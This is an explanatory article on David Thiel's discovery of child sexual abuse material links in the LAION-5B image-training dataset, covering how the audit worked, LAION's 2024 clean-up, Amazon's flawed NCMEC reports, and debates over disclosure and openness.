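# David Thiel's case for auditing web-scale training datasets before release

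## What did Thiel find in LAION-5B, and what did he conclude?

In December 2023, computer security researcher David Thiel showed that LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image generators, contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video of children being sexually abused or exploited. LAION-5B is a web-scale dataset, a collection of millions to billions of items that software gathers automatically from the open web. The German non-profit LAION released it in 2022 as an index of about 5.85 billion captioned image links, and developers trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on parts of it. Thiel concluded that whoever compiles such a dataset must check it before sharing it.

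Thiel's background is in testing and securing software. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *David Thiel*, an undated staff biography, he managed a security consulting and research team at iSEC Partners and later NCC Group, then worked on security and safety at Facebook. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that at Facebook he also took up what he calls human safety issues, such as sextortion and stalking. Around the middle of 2020 he moved to the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied the misuse of online platforms, and he was its chief technologist when the LAION study came out. The biography now lists him as former chief technologist and as a "Big Data Architect", without naming an employer.

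Before the LAION study, *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, June 2023), a joint report of the Observatory and the child safety non-profit Thorn, described how people were using open-source image models to make CSAM. According to O'Brien and Hadero's (2023) Associated Press story, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, researchers then believed that a model could do this only by combining what it had learned separately from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children. Nobody had measured whether the training data contained actual CSAM.

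### How LAION built the dataset

LAION's founder, the German teacher Christoph Schuhmann, didn't want a few powerful companies to control AI development. Those companies had trained their models on private collections of hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images, and outsiders had nothing comparable.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they built the dataset from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived public web pages since 2008. Their software searched the code of the archived pages for images with alt text, the short description a web author writes for screen readers and search engines. About 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the images. After discarding tiny files and near-empty captions, the team compared each picture with its caption using CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents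 its content, so that similar items have similar numbers. They measured how well an image embedding *u* matched a caption embedding *v* by the cosine of the angle between them, *u·v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), which is 1 when the two point the same way. LAION dropped every pair whose cosine was too low, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion images and left just under 6 billion.

LAION published a very large table. Each row holds a link to an image, its caption, its dimensions, its CLIP score, and separate estimates of how likely it is to carry a watermark and to be "not safe for work". LAION kept no pictures, and Thiel gives copyright as one reason. LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, had argued in a public chat that image licences did not apply to a project that distributes no images, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*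 (2023). Schuhmann and colleagues gave size as another reason, writing that they could not offer an archive of something so big.

A developer who wants to train on LAION-5B therefore has to download the images, and LAION supplied a free tool for doing so. Ten machines could download everything in about a week. The developer's disks then hold the images, including any illegal ones. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set without extraordinary precautions would "absolutely have CSAM".

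LAION had itself downloaded all those images once to compute the embeddings, then deleted them. Much of Thiel's criticism concerns the period when LAION had the images.

### The tip and the three totals

Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, helped lead Thiel to the problem. Champandard had found an entry in LAION-5B with a caption that appeared to describe CSAM. He had also noticed that a similar complaint, sent in August 2022 to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, had gone unanswered for seven months. When he raised the matter publicly, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, replied that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none.

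Thiel first ran the tipster's sample through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images by how they look, and got no match. This led him to consider how to search properly. From September 2023, he sampled the entries most likely to be illegal and refined the search as matches came in. He combined several kinds of fingerprint matching with the dataset's own embeddings and a classifier, a model that estimates how likely an image is to be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a hotline with authority to receive and assess such material, confirmed what it could. The Stanford researchers did not view the images.

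Thiel published his results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* on 20 December 2023. In the abstract, he reports "many hundreds" of known instances of CSAM, plus new candidates that outside parties verified. The press gave three different totals, which do not count the same thing.

- **3,226** is the number of suspected instances. The report's own phrase, as quoted in Blaze Media's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset*, is "dataset entries of suspected CSAM". One picture can sit under several entries, so the AP's "more than 3,200 images" is a little loose.
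- **1,008** is the part that outside parties validated. LAION (2024) takes it to mean links that still led to a live picture in December 2023. Some of the pictures occurred more than once, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).
- **1,679** comes from The Verge, where David (2023), in *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset*, wrote of "at least" that many illegal images. It fits neither of the other totals, and the AP, 404 Media and The Register do not mention it. Stanford's repository shows six modifications to the report's record in the week after publication, so the number may come from an early version, but that is a guess.

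The first two figures are the best ones to cite, as long as they keep the labels "suspected" and "validated". Both are tiny fractions of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries, with 3,226 being about one in 1.8 million. That fraction is a poor estimate of how common CSAM was in the dataset, though, because Thiel's team examined only some 32 million entries. The report calls its total a significant undercount, which LAION disputes.

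### The filters LAION already had

Vencu wrote in the same public chat in 2021 that the LAION team had tried to remove illegal images but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". For LAION-5B, the team used CLIP embeddings to find and delete content it judged illegal. It kept pornographic and otherwise offensive images but tagged them, so that researchers could study them and each user could decide what to exclude. About 3% of the images were tagged "not safe for work".

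Schuhmann and colleagues warned that harmful images were likely to get past LAION-5B's automated filters, and recommended the dataset for academic use only. They wrote that putting a model into production on the data as it stood would be "neither safe nor responsible". Schuhmann (2021) had attached a similar warning to a smaller predecessor in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, two years before the Stanford study. But LAION released the dataset's table under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose, and one of the project's two sponsors was Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

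Thiel gave LAION some credit because he could use its tags to decide where to look, but he criticised how it had chosen which images to delete. The team had picked a set of words and used CLIP to find images that resembled them. Some of those words made sense, he told Hendrix, but others named a legal category, which a model trained on pictures and captions does not learn to recognise. He said that if LAION had consulted a child safety organisation, it could have filtered out "100% of all known samples" during the crawl. Filtering against a list of known images would have missed any that were not yet catalogued, but the tool already existed and LAION did not use it. In *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children* (Jones, 2023), Thiel said his impression was that "AI enthusiasts" without much experience of safety measures had built the dataset.

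LAION (2023) replied that it had "developed and published our own rigorous filters" before release, and pointed to its 2021 announcement for details. It added that its datasets offered only links, that it was working with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, and that it was taking the datasets down until it could be sure they were safe. Thiel had not accused LAION of doing nothing, which is the charge this reply answers. Publishing a filter lets other people inspect it but doesn't show that it works. By August 2024 LAION had accepted the technical point. It wrote that links to illegal content had "slipped through our filters" and that the best current filters "alone are not reliable enough". It also wrote that anyone compiling web data should get lists of known material from the hotlines, which is more or less what Thiel had said LAION should have done.

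### The argument for auditing first

What follows reconstructs Thiel's argument from his report and the interviews he gave around its release, since he never set the argument out as premises and a conclusion.

1. A crawl of the open web will pick up illegal images.
2. The curator, meaning the person or organisation that compiles and releases the dataset, can screen them out most easily while collecting.
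3. Nobody can recall copies after release.
4. Models trained on those copies carry the effects onward.
5. Therefore the audit must come before release.

The first step is hard to dispute. Many large platforms check pictures against lists of known CSAM, but they usually do so at upload. A picture posted before the checks began, or before a hotline had catalogued it, can stay up for years, and a crawl collects such pictures from a decade or more. LAION is not a special case. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines a successor, DataComp CommonPool, whose makers also drew on Common Crawl and released links. However, the premise complicates the conclusion. Bryce Westlake, who teaches forensic science, told 404 Media that curators cannot possibly remove all of the CSAM. If he is right, an audit before release can reduce the amount in a dataset but not eliminate it.

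The way LAION worked is the best evidence for the second step. While LAION's machines had each picture in memory, they could have computed a fingerprint and compared it with the hotlines' lists. A later auditor must download the pictures again, and Thiel found that about 30% of the links he checked were already dead. People who downloaded the pictures before those links died may still have them on their disks, where no outside auditor can look.

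Thiel seems to have arrived at the third step during the work itself. He told Hendrix that his first idea was to find the bad entries and delete them. But the datasets were in repositories that log every change, so deleting those entries would have published a list of exactly the links that led to CSAM. LAION later solved this by removing tens of millions of other links at the same time, which hides the illegal ones among them. It could not change the copies other people already had, and could only urge their owners to switch to the cleaned version. By the end, Thiel thought the LAION datasets "kind of just need to be scratched", with perhaps a few copies kept for research.

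The fourth step is the weakest. Thiel grants in the report that the amount of CSAM he found does not necessarily show a drastic effect on what models produce, beyond their ability to combine the separate concepts of sexual activity and children. He says only that the material "likely does still exert influence", and that repeated copies of one picture may reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. The Stanford Internet Observatory's accompanying announcement, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, is much bolder. Thiel attributed the early Stable Diffusion models' ability to produce such material partly to their developers' decision to train on both explicit images and images of children. By that account, deleting every illegal link would have left much of the capability in place.

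The conclusion does not need a strong version of this step, because storing and sharing pictures of a child's abuse harms that child regardless of what a model learns from them. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, told 404 Media that keeping the images out of any collection, including datasets, is "massive" for a victim. The fourth step adds that releasing a model is permanent. Many people have an early version of Stable Diffusion on their own computers, and "we can't take that back", as C3P's Lloyd Richardson told the AP.

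Thiel told 404 Media that the purpose of collecting the images makes the difference: "You're operationalizing it by training the models on those things." This answers the defence that the internet contains illegal images, so any large copy of it will too, and that the fault lies with whoever put them online. His point applies more to the developer who trains a model than to the curator who supplies the list, but LAION intended its list for training. Schuhmann and colleagues subtitled their paper "An open large-scale dataset for training next generation image-text models". LAION-5B was also a selection from the internet rather than a copy of it. LAION had discarded nine in ten images and kept those it judged most useful for training, so it was already checking every image, but for a different property.

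Thiel's recommendations go further than the five steps. The report, as quoted in Courthouse News' *AI text-to-image generators being trained on images of child sexual abuse*, says that web-scale datasets should ideally be "restricted to research settings only", and that public models should be trained on "more curated and well-sourced" collections. He told the AP that training on an internet-wide scrape belonged in "a research operation, if anything". He bases this on what a check against known lists, though easy, would miss: uncatalogued CSAM, intimate pictures that people never agreed to share, and borderline material, some of which the report describes as "essentially certain" to be in any scrape of this size, even after filtering.

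LAION had taken nearly the opposite view, planning for outsiders to audit the dataset after its release. Schuhmann and colleagues presented the public release as the first chance for the community "to audit and refine a dataset of this magnitude", and asked users to report whatever the filters had missed. Thiel's study was such an audit, and he told Hendrix that he could do it only because LAION had been open about its data. He did not want curators to respond by hiding their data, and thought that outsiders should be able to audit the training sets of closed models as well.

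## How does an audit work, and what does it miss?

An outside auditor of LAION-5B starts with billions of links to images, not the images themselves. In the United States, the auditor can't legally open those links to check for CSAM, because viewing, searching for or possessing it is a federal crime, even by accident, according to 404 Media. This partly explains why nobody had counted the illegal images before Thiel did. He told Hendrix that people in the field had noticed worrying captions, but anyone who looked for the matching images would have broken the law.

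A few organizations may legally view child sexual abuse images. Canadian law makes exceptions for research, and C3P's analysts can view, verify and report what they receive. In Britain, the IWF has an agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service that lets it download and keep such images for its work. Two forensics researchers at Purdue University, Marcus Rogers and Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, have law enforcement status through a local police force and do this work in a secured room on the force's premises. Thiel's team had no such status, so it used software to process the images and left the viewing to C3P.

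Britain has since moved to let more people run tests, though on models rather than datasets. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a power for ministers to authorise organisations to test whether a technology, such as an AI model, can produce CSAM, without committing an offence. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, from November 2025, explains that the power was needed because companies were "legally blocked" from such tests or ran a serious legal risk, so they couldn't find out whether their safeguards worked. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. But the power was not in force when the Act became law, and it has no effect until ministers write regulations and Parliament approves them. It also concerns what a technology can create, so it doesn't obviously help someone who wants to examine a dataset's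 contents.

The nearest American proposal is the PROACTIV AI Data Act. Senator Cornyn says it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary practices for screening training data for known CSAM, and would give companies that follow them limited protection from liability. LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), a bill tracker's page, lists no action after the bill's referral to a Senate committee.

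### What each check contributes

The Stanford team started with PhotoDNA because the team already used it to check all the social media it collected. PhotoDNA reduces a picture to a perceptual hash, a short code for its broad visual pattern, roughly what would remain if the picture were shrunk to a thumbnail. Two copies of a photograph at different sizes get nearly the same code. The software compares a new picture's code with each code on a list of catalogued CSAM and reports a match when two codes are close enough. The team sent Microsoft a link to each image, and Microsoft's servers fetched the image, computed the code and returned the result.

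The team began with the entries that LAION's own tags rated most likely to be explicit, and passed the matches to C3P. C3P's analysts removed false matches, sorted the rest by type of abuse, and marked the pictures where they couldn't tell the person's age. The team then used the confirmed images as starting points for the next search. A stray photograph among them, such as the toaster in Thiel's example, would have misdirected that search.

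To find more candidates, the team used the embeddings that came with the dataset. They ran a nearest-neighbour search, in which software ranked other entries by how close their embeddings were to that of a confirmed image. Close neighbours resemble the image more in theme than in appearance and may be legal, so the ranking only determines what to scan next. The search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA. However, this method tends to find more of what the auditor has already found, and may never reach material that looks like none of it.

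PhotoDNA can't match a picture that no hotline has catalogued, so the team used a classifier from Thorn on candidates PhotoDNA had not flagged. A classifier has to load the picture, so the team set up a temporary cloud environment to run it. They sent only the links with the highest scores to C3P.

An audit sends so few images to a hotline because even an accurate classifier can flag a huge number of harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset of 5.85 billion images contains 5,000 illegal ones, and that a classifier catches all of them but wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand. It would flag about 5.85 million harmless images, over a thousand for each illegal one, and hotline staff would have to look at them all. A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms but miss more illegal images.

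Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, nonetheless considers such tools good enough to require. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that large platforms will have to detect CSAM nobody has fingerprinted in publicly shared content from February 2027, if Parliament agrees. However, platforms can check posts as they arrive, while an auditor of a finished dataset has to check everything at once.

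Classifiers do worse at removing all pictures of children, a broader task that Thiel had suggested as one way to reformulate the LAION datasets. Cretu (2025) found that current detectors cannot remove every picture of a child from a dataset. The study used pictures of children wearing glasses as a lawful stand-in for CSAM. A model trained on the filtered data took only a few more attempts to produce such a picture than one trained on the unfiltered data.

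The team's last check compared hashes, which didn't require opening links. NCMEC, the American hotline, gave the team access to its cryptographic hashes of known CSAM, and the dataset's metadata already included hashes of the same kind. The comparison is quick even for billions of entries, and a match means, for practical purposes, that the two files are identical. But resizing or re-saving a picture changes its hash completely, so the check misses altered copies. Thiel called this "not the most desirable way to do it", but it still found a number of known images because the dataset was so large.

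### What it costs to scan everything

Thiel told Hendrix that Microsoft's service accepts five queries a second by default. At that rate, scanning 5.85 billion links would take about 37 years. Even the 32 million entries his team examined would take 74 days. An outsider therefore has to sample, and the result depends on how well they choose the sample.

The rate limit doesn't apply to a curator, because it is a quota on one online service and has little to do with the work of fingerprinting. The ten machines that could download LAION-5B in a week would handle about 9,700 images a second, nearly 2,000 times the default rate. Fingerprinting an image also takes much less computation than the CLIP comparison LAION was already running. Thiel also suggested that an organisation with a full copy of the images could still compute perceptual hashes for all of them, which would be more thorough than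 anything he could do with links.

Even the slow route is practical for a smaller dataset. *From Pixels to Prose* (Singla, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes PixelProse, an early example of a dataset whose makers screened images with PhotoDNA before release. It holds over 16 million images with machine-written captions. About 6.2 million came from CommonPool, LAION-5B's successor, and the team checked its CommonPool sample against PhotoDNA. At five images a second, checking 6.2 million takes about two weeks. The team did not run this check on its other two sources, which had already gone through commercial filters.

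PhotoDNA returned 92 matches, and the team removed them all. Singla and colleagues think they were probably false positives, because Google's Gemini service, which blocks images on child safety grounds, had not flagged them. This is weak evidence, as Gemini's filter is also automated and could have missed them. A hotline's analysts could have settled the question by viewing the images. Removing all 92 was still the right decision, since the loss is negligible in a dataset of 16 million, but we can learn very little from the number about how much CSAM CommonPool contains.

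### The clean-up of 2024

LAION released a revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, eight months after withdrawing the original. It had obtained 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the IWF, and a further list from Thiel, and compared them with exact hashes it had computed for LAION-5B in early 2023. LAION had computed these so that developers could check that an image was still the original, because someone could take over an old web address and plant a new picture there. In 2024 they also let LAION find suspect entries without opening any links.

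| Who supplied the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All lists, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

The three match figures add up to 2,861, not the 2,236 that LAION gives as their sum, so the lists overlap. C3P and the IWF can account for at most 1,147 of the removed links, so at least 1,089, nearly half, came only from Thiel.

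The hotlines' lists probably missed so many for two reasons. Thiel used PhotoDNA, which recognises resized copies, while LAION matched exact files. His list also seems to have included entries that nobody had confirmed, since its 3,114 hashes come close to his 3,226 suspected instances and far exceed the 1,008 that outside parties validated. Even if all 1,008 were among the links that only he supplied, 81 of those links would still lack confirmation, and the real number is probably much higher. It is unclear why some 1,400 of his hashes matched nothing. If all 3,114 came from LAION-5B, as the length of the list suggests, exact matching failed on 45% of them.

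These figures also bear on Thiel's claim that LAION could have filtered out "100% of all known samples" during the crawl. The claim is close to true by definition if "known" means "on the list that the curator checks, on the day of the check", but in practice there is no single list. LAION was already working with the IWF in December 2023, and the IWF's hashes matched just 18 links, under 1% of those LAION eventually removed. A curator who consulted only this respected hotline could have deleted 18 entries and announced a clean dataset in good faith. Perceptual matching would presumably have caught more, but the choice of list would still have mattered a great deal.

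Hash lists also grow, so a picture that a hotline catalogued in 2023 was not on any list when LAION released the dataset in 2022. Without the date on which each matching hash was added, nobody can work out how many of the 2,236 LAION could have caught at the time. Hash matching cannot detect new images at all, as the factsheet for the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) acknowledges about border officers' scans of phones. Thiel's "100%" therefore overstates what would have happened. His underlying complaint still holds, because a check with perceptual hashes in 2022 would have taken little effort and removed many of the images he found. But a curator would have to repeat the check as the lists grew. LAION is careful to describe the new dataset only as free of links known to its partners as of July 2024.

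### Is 2,236 a ceiling?

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to potential CSAM known to its partners, and says this "clearly refutes" claims of many thousands. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, calls its own total "inherently a significant undercount" because hash lists are incomplete, links die, he didn't have LAION's original images, and classifiers for unsafe content make mistakes.

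The two sides are partly counting different things. LAION is counting links that still work. Hotlines work to get known material taken down, so many of the 2,236 matched links are probably dead, and the number of live ones must be lower. That is a fair argument about the matched links, but it doesn't limit how many illegal images the dataset could contain, because an exact hash can't detect an uncatalogued picture, or even a resized copy of a catalogued one. Copies are common in this dataset. Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, cite an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B, about 12% of the total. The dataset could therefore contain more than 2,236 illegal images even if we count only pictures that C3P and the IWF already knew about.

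LAION also subtracts Thiel's 1,008 live links from its 2,236 and infers that the remaining 1,228 are very likely dead. This doesn't follow, because Thiel's team examined about half a percent of the dataset, and a link it never tried could easily still work.

Thiel's estimates of the true total are loose. If 30% of links are dead, and illegal images disappear at the same rate as the rest, the true total is 1/0.7 times the observed one, or about 43% higher. He told Hendrix 30 to 50%, because he expected CSAM to disappear faster than most content. He then gave a "gut feeling" of two to five times what the study had found, and moments later said the problem was "not massively bigger" than he could detect. No calculation supports the larger multiple. LAION's method has one advantage here, because a fingerprint from early 2023 can still match after the link has died, and it did not find a large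 number of additional known images.

The most reliable counts are the 1,129 matches with C3P's list and the 18 with the IWF's, because an exact match links an entry to a file or address that a hotline had already catalogued. They support a minimum of somewhat over 1,100 entries. Thiel is right that the total is higher, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Deleting entries without publishing a list

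LAION still had to remove the suspect links without creating the public record of deletions that Thiel had worried about. He told Hendrix he wasn't sure whether publishing one was legal, and concluded that the datasets needed a much bigger change, such as removing all explicit material, rather than a list of corrections.

LAION removed the 2,236 suspect links along with about 65 million other entries, or roughly 29,000 for every suspect link. It chose these other entries, which made up 1.1% of the dataset, by combining its explicit-content tags with text filters based on advice from child protection organisations. A second, stricter version removes 176 million entries, including most of the pornography. People who still have the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete everything LAION removed without learning which entries were suspect.

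The bulk removal may also have caught illegal images that matched no hash, though nobody can say how many. It makes the record of deletions much less useful to an offender, and researchers lose little. Merchant and colleagues, for example, have since drawn 19 million images from the stricter version of LAION's dataset for their own, which could include anything LAION's filters missed.

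## Who must be told what an audit finds, and what records does that require?

LAION says it learned of the problem from a Bloomberg journalist one day before Thiel's report came out, and it could not begin its clean-up until then. It complains that Stanford had known for weeks or even months. The researchers had not contacted LAION, but Stanford's announcement of the study says they had reported the links to two hotlines, NCMEC and C3P.

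LAION considers Thiel to have breached normal practice in security research, where the person who finds a flaw tells the maker first and allows time for a repair. Thiel must have known the custom, given his background in computer security. LAION took the dataset down the day it learned of the report, so with an earlier warning it would probably have done so sooner, and fewer people would have downloaded the dataset that autumn.

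Eight months before LAION published this complaint, Thiel told Hendrix that he wanted the paper to get across that "datasets can't be compiled in that way anymore". He meant this for everyone who builds datasets, with LAION as the example. He also said that the original tipster had failed to get anyone to act. That failure may have made a private approach look pointless, although the complaint that went unanswered for seven months had gone to Hugging Face, not LAION.

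The comparison with software is limited because a software maker can send out a fix, while LAION could neither change the copies people had already downloaded nor remove the pictures from the websites that hosted them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports that when someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a LAION member replied that the website was responsible because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". Hotlines can get pictures taken down at the source, so it made sense to tell them first. Telling LAION was also risky because, if it had hurried to delete only the bad entries, its public change log would have become the list of links that Thiel feared.

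But LAION seems to be right that Thiel could have asked it to withdraw the whole dataset without naming a single link, and that giving a few weeks' notice would have been little trouble for him. LAION acted on a direct approach in 2024, when Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children, none of them CSAM. It could confirm the problem in only some of them and removed every entry that matched, though by then it was already in the middle of a safety review.

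### Amazon's million reports

Reporting an image to a hotline does little good if the report omits where the image came from. In 2025, Amazon scanned the material it had gathered to train its AI models, removed whatever matched a database of known CSAM, and reported the matches to NCMEC. This is close to what Thiel had wanted from LAION. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, AI-related reports rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and these "contained no actionable information". Other companies filed more than 12,000 reports about CSAM in training data.

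Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting system, the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon had given almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it, or whether it was still online. "There's nothing then that can be done with those reports," she said in the January 2026 story, which The Star also ran as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*. Amazon replied that because it had obtained the data from outside sources, "we don't have the data that comprises an actionable report". It added that it used an "over-inclusive threshold", meaning that it counted even fairly loose resemblances as matches to avoid missing anything, and that this produced many false positives.

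Amazon later had people review all 1,098,047 matches and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. It retracted the other 1,093,671 reports, or 99.6%, as false positives. NCMEC's figure of 1.1 million reports is therefore a very poor measure of how much CSAM was in Amazon's data.

Amazon also says it has now given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images. This is hard to reconcile with its explanation in January, because it means Amazon either had the addresses all along or was able to recover them once it tried.

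### How loose matching produces so many errors

Perceptual hashes, like classifiers, can raise more false alarms than true ones in a huge dataset. If a scan of *N* images finds *T* true matches, and a fraction *f* of the remaining images match by mistake, then the share of flags that are wrong is roughly *fN* / (*T* + *fN*).

Suppose a developer scans 5 billion images, 2,000 of which are true matches, using software that makes one false match per million images. The scan produces about 5,000 false matches, so about 71% of the 7,000 flags are wrong. With one false match per hundred million, only about 50 of 2,050 flags would be wrong, but a setting that strict would probably miss more altered copies.

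Amazon says only that it scanned "billions" of items. If it scanned 5 billion, its software made a false match about once in every 4,600 items, an error rate that would be tolerable for someone checking a few hundred pictures.

Loose matching is tolerable for cleaning a dataset. Amazon lost about a million harmless items out of billions, which can hardly affect a model. But every false match that gets reported takes up the time of people looking for children in danger. A developer can reasonably delete every loose match, but should have someone review the matches before reporting them. Amazon deleted and reported the same million items and reviewed them afterwards.

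### The checkbox that misled the public

In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn blames both Amazon and NCMEC for the confusion over Amazon's numbers. She had studied how companies report AI-related abuse and had spent months wondering what the numbers meant. NCMEC's reporting form has a single checkbox for "Generative AI". A company might tick it because a user made CSAM with its AI model, a user asked the model for it, or a scan found old photographs of abuse in training data.

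In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with that box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The New York Times presented the total as a flood of AI-generated images, and the press release for a Senate bill about CSAM in AI models repeated the claim. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn faults NCMEC for keeping an ambiguous form even though it had known for at least a year that companies used the box differently, and for not correcting the misunderstanding for six months. She faults Amazon for sending reports that were "useless at best and false positives at worst", when a few sentences at the start would have explained what they were.

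NCMEC answered her within a day or so. It said it was in the early stages of rebuilding the reporting system, but that companies decide what to put in their reports, and that Amazon had left out even the file and its hash. It had learned about the false positives only the week before. NCMEC's answer is persuasive about the individual reports, since no redesign of the form could have supplied an address that Amazon chose not to send. But NCMEC itself gave the public the totals, and it could have explained that the box had several meanings.

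Pfefferkorn's letter contains a small example of the same problem. She first wrote that all 380,000 reports were of known CSAM, because Amazon had described them as matches against a database of real victims. She corrected this in an update after considering Amazon's statement about its threshold.

### What a usable report contains

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* divides reports into two kinds. A "referral" contains enough information for police to investigate, usually details of a user, the imagery and a possible location. An "informational" report contains too little, or concerns a picture that many people have already reported. A scan of training data will seldom produce a referral, because the developer has a picture from a crawl but no associated user account.

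It can still lead to the picture's removal. NCMEC sent platforms more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and the pictures came down after 2.6 days on average. To send a notice, NCMEC has to know which site holds the picture. Provenance, the record of where a data item came from, when someone collected it and how they processed it, can identify that site.

| Record | What a hotline can do with it |
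|---|---|
| Source address | Ask the site to remove the picture, and tell police where it appeared |
| Collection date | Look for the right version of a page that has since changed |
| Supplier | Warn others who received the same data |
| Type of match | Act on an exact match, or have an analyst check a perceptual one first |
| The file or its hash | Compare it with the hotline's own list |

The last two come from the scan itself, so any developer who scans has them. Someone has to record the first three when the data is collected and keep them attached to each item as it passes from one company to the next. Developers routinely resize, rename and merge files, and a picture that has been through this without its record may be impossible to trace.

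Illegal material was easier to trace in LAION-5B than in Amazon's data. LAION, a small non-profit, had released the dataset with such material in it, but each entry was a link, so Thiel's team could send C3P the address of every suspect picture. Amazon removed the material from its data but at first couldn't, or didn't, say where it had been.

NCMEC listed Amazon among companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked the information needed to determine where an offence took place, but noted "significant reporting improvements" in early 2026. Amazon says it has changed its scanning to reduce false positives and will include actionable details in its reports where it has them.

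Thiel, commenting on the Amazon case in January 2026, asked for more openness about "how companies are gathering and analysing the data". He told Bloomberg that companies rushing to release new models put collecting data quickly well ahead of checking that it is safe. This may be changing. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, told Bloomberg of a "big shift" over the previous year in how many companies wanted help cleaning their datasets. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all said that they scan their training data. Google and OpenAI said that they have reported suspected CSAM from it and Anthropic said that it had reported none, but outsiders cannot verify these claims.

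### Are open datasets punished for being open?

LAION published its index, an outsider checked it, and LAION had to withdraw it for eight months. Companies that trained on private crawls of the same web did not go through this. A curator might reasonably conclude that publishing nothing is safer, and Thiel told Hendrix that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had come with less information about their training.

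Thiel expected people to treat his study as an argument against open-source AI, and he rejected that reading. He suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, and he wanted their training data to be "publicly auditable" too. The Amazon case supports him because it shows that keeping a dataset private doesn't keep CSAM out of it. Amazon confirmed 4,376 images, nearly twice the 2,236 suspect links that LAION removed, though the datasets may differ greatly in size and the two organisations counted differently.

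Treating open and closed developers equally should mean inspecting the closed ones, not relaxing scrutiny of the open ones, but how to do so is less clear. If a company published every link in its training data, it would give offenders the same directory that Thiel worried about in LAION's case. It would be safer for the company to compute hashes of its images and let a hotline compare them with the hotline's lists of known abuse images, much as Thiel's team compared LAION's hashes with NCMEC's. The public would learn the result without seeing the data. The dataset would not be "publicly auditable", but the check would show whether it contained abuse images that had already been catalogued.

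Years can pass before anyone inspects an open dataset, although LAION is right to say in defense of openness that it "empowers anyone to inspect and see what's inside". In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P)'s *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported on NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detection tools. NudeNet had been available to download since June 2019. C3P found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be CSAM or other harmful material involving minors, about one in a thousand. More than 120 showed victims who had already been identified. C3P searched only for material it already knew of, so the true number may be higher.

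C3P got the images removed from the site that distributed the collection. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. C3P reviewed 50 of these works and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier or model. The 13 research groups may well have had illegal images on their computers for years without knowing it, and some were presumably trying to make the internet safer.

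C3P advises anyone who distributes or uses a training dataset to take steps to make sure it contains no CSAM, if necessary with help from an organisation that can verify images. Distributors should also give users a way to report what they find. C3P also wants university ethics boards to ask where a project's data comes from and to require reasonable checks before approving it. Involving ethics boards seems especially useful, because a board can stop a project before the data is downloaded, and many researchers already need a board's approval. But boards would need to learn what to ask, since their usual questions about volunteers and consent forms don't fit a dataset assembled from the web.

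A finding also has to reach the people who already have copies, and usually nobody knows who they are. Rachel Hong and colleagues note in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that people had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets more than 2.2 million times. When LAION withdrew LAION-5B, it could only post a notice on its website and hope that users saw it. It now asks anyone who wants the revised version to state their affiliation, which would give it a list of people to contact about any further problem.

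### Description is not screening

Thiel thought lawmakers should start with transparency, before "strict legal regulations on how things are distributed". He said this in 2023 when Hendrix asked him about a transparency bill in Congress, which he said he hadn't read. His view is slightly at odds with his report, in which he wanted web-scale datasets kept to research settings, but he may have meant that restriction as good practice rather than law.

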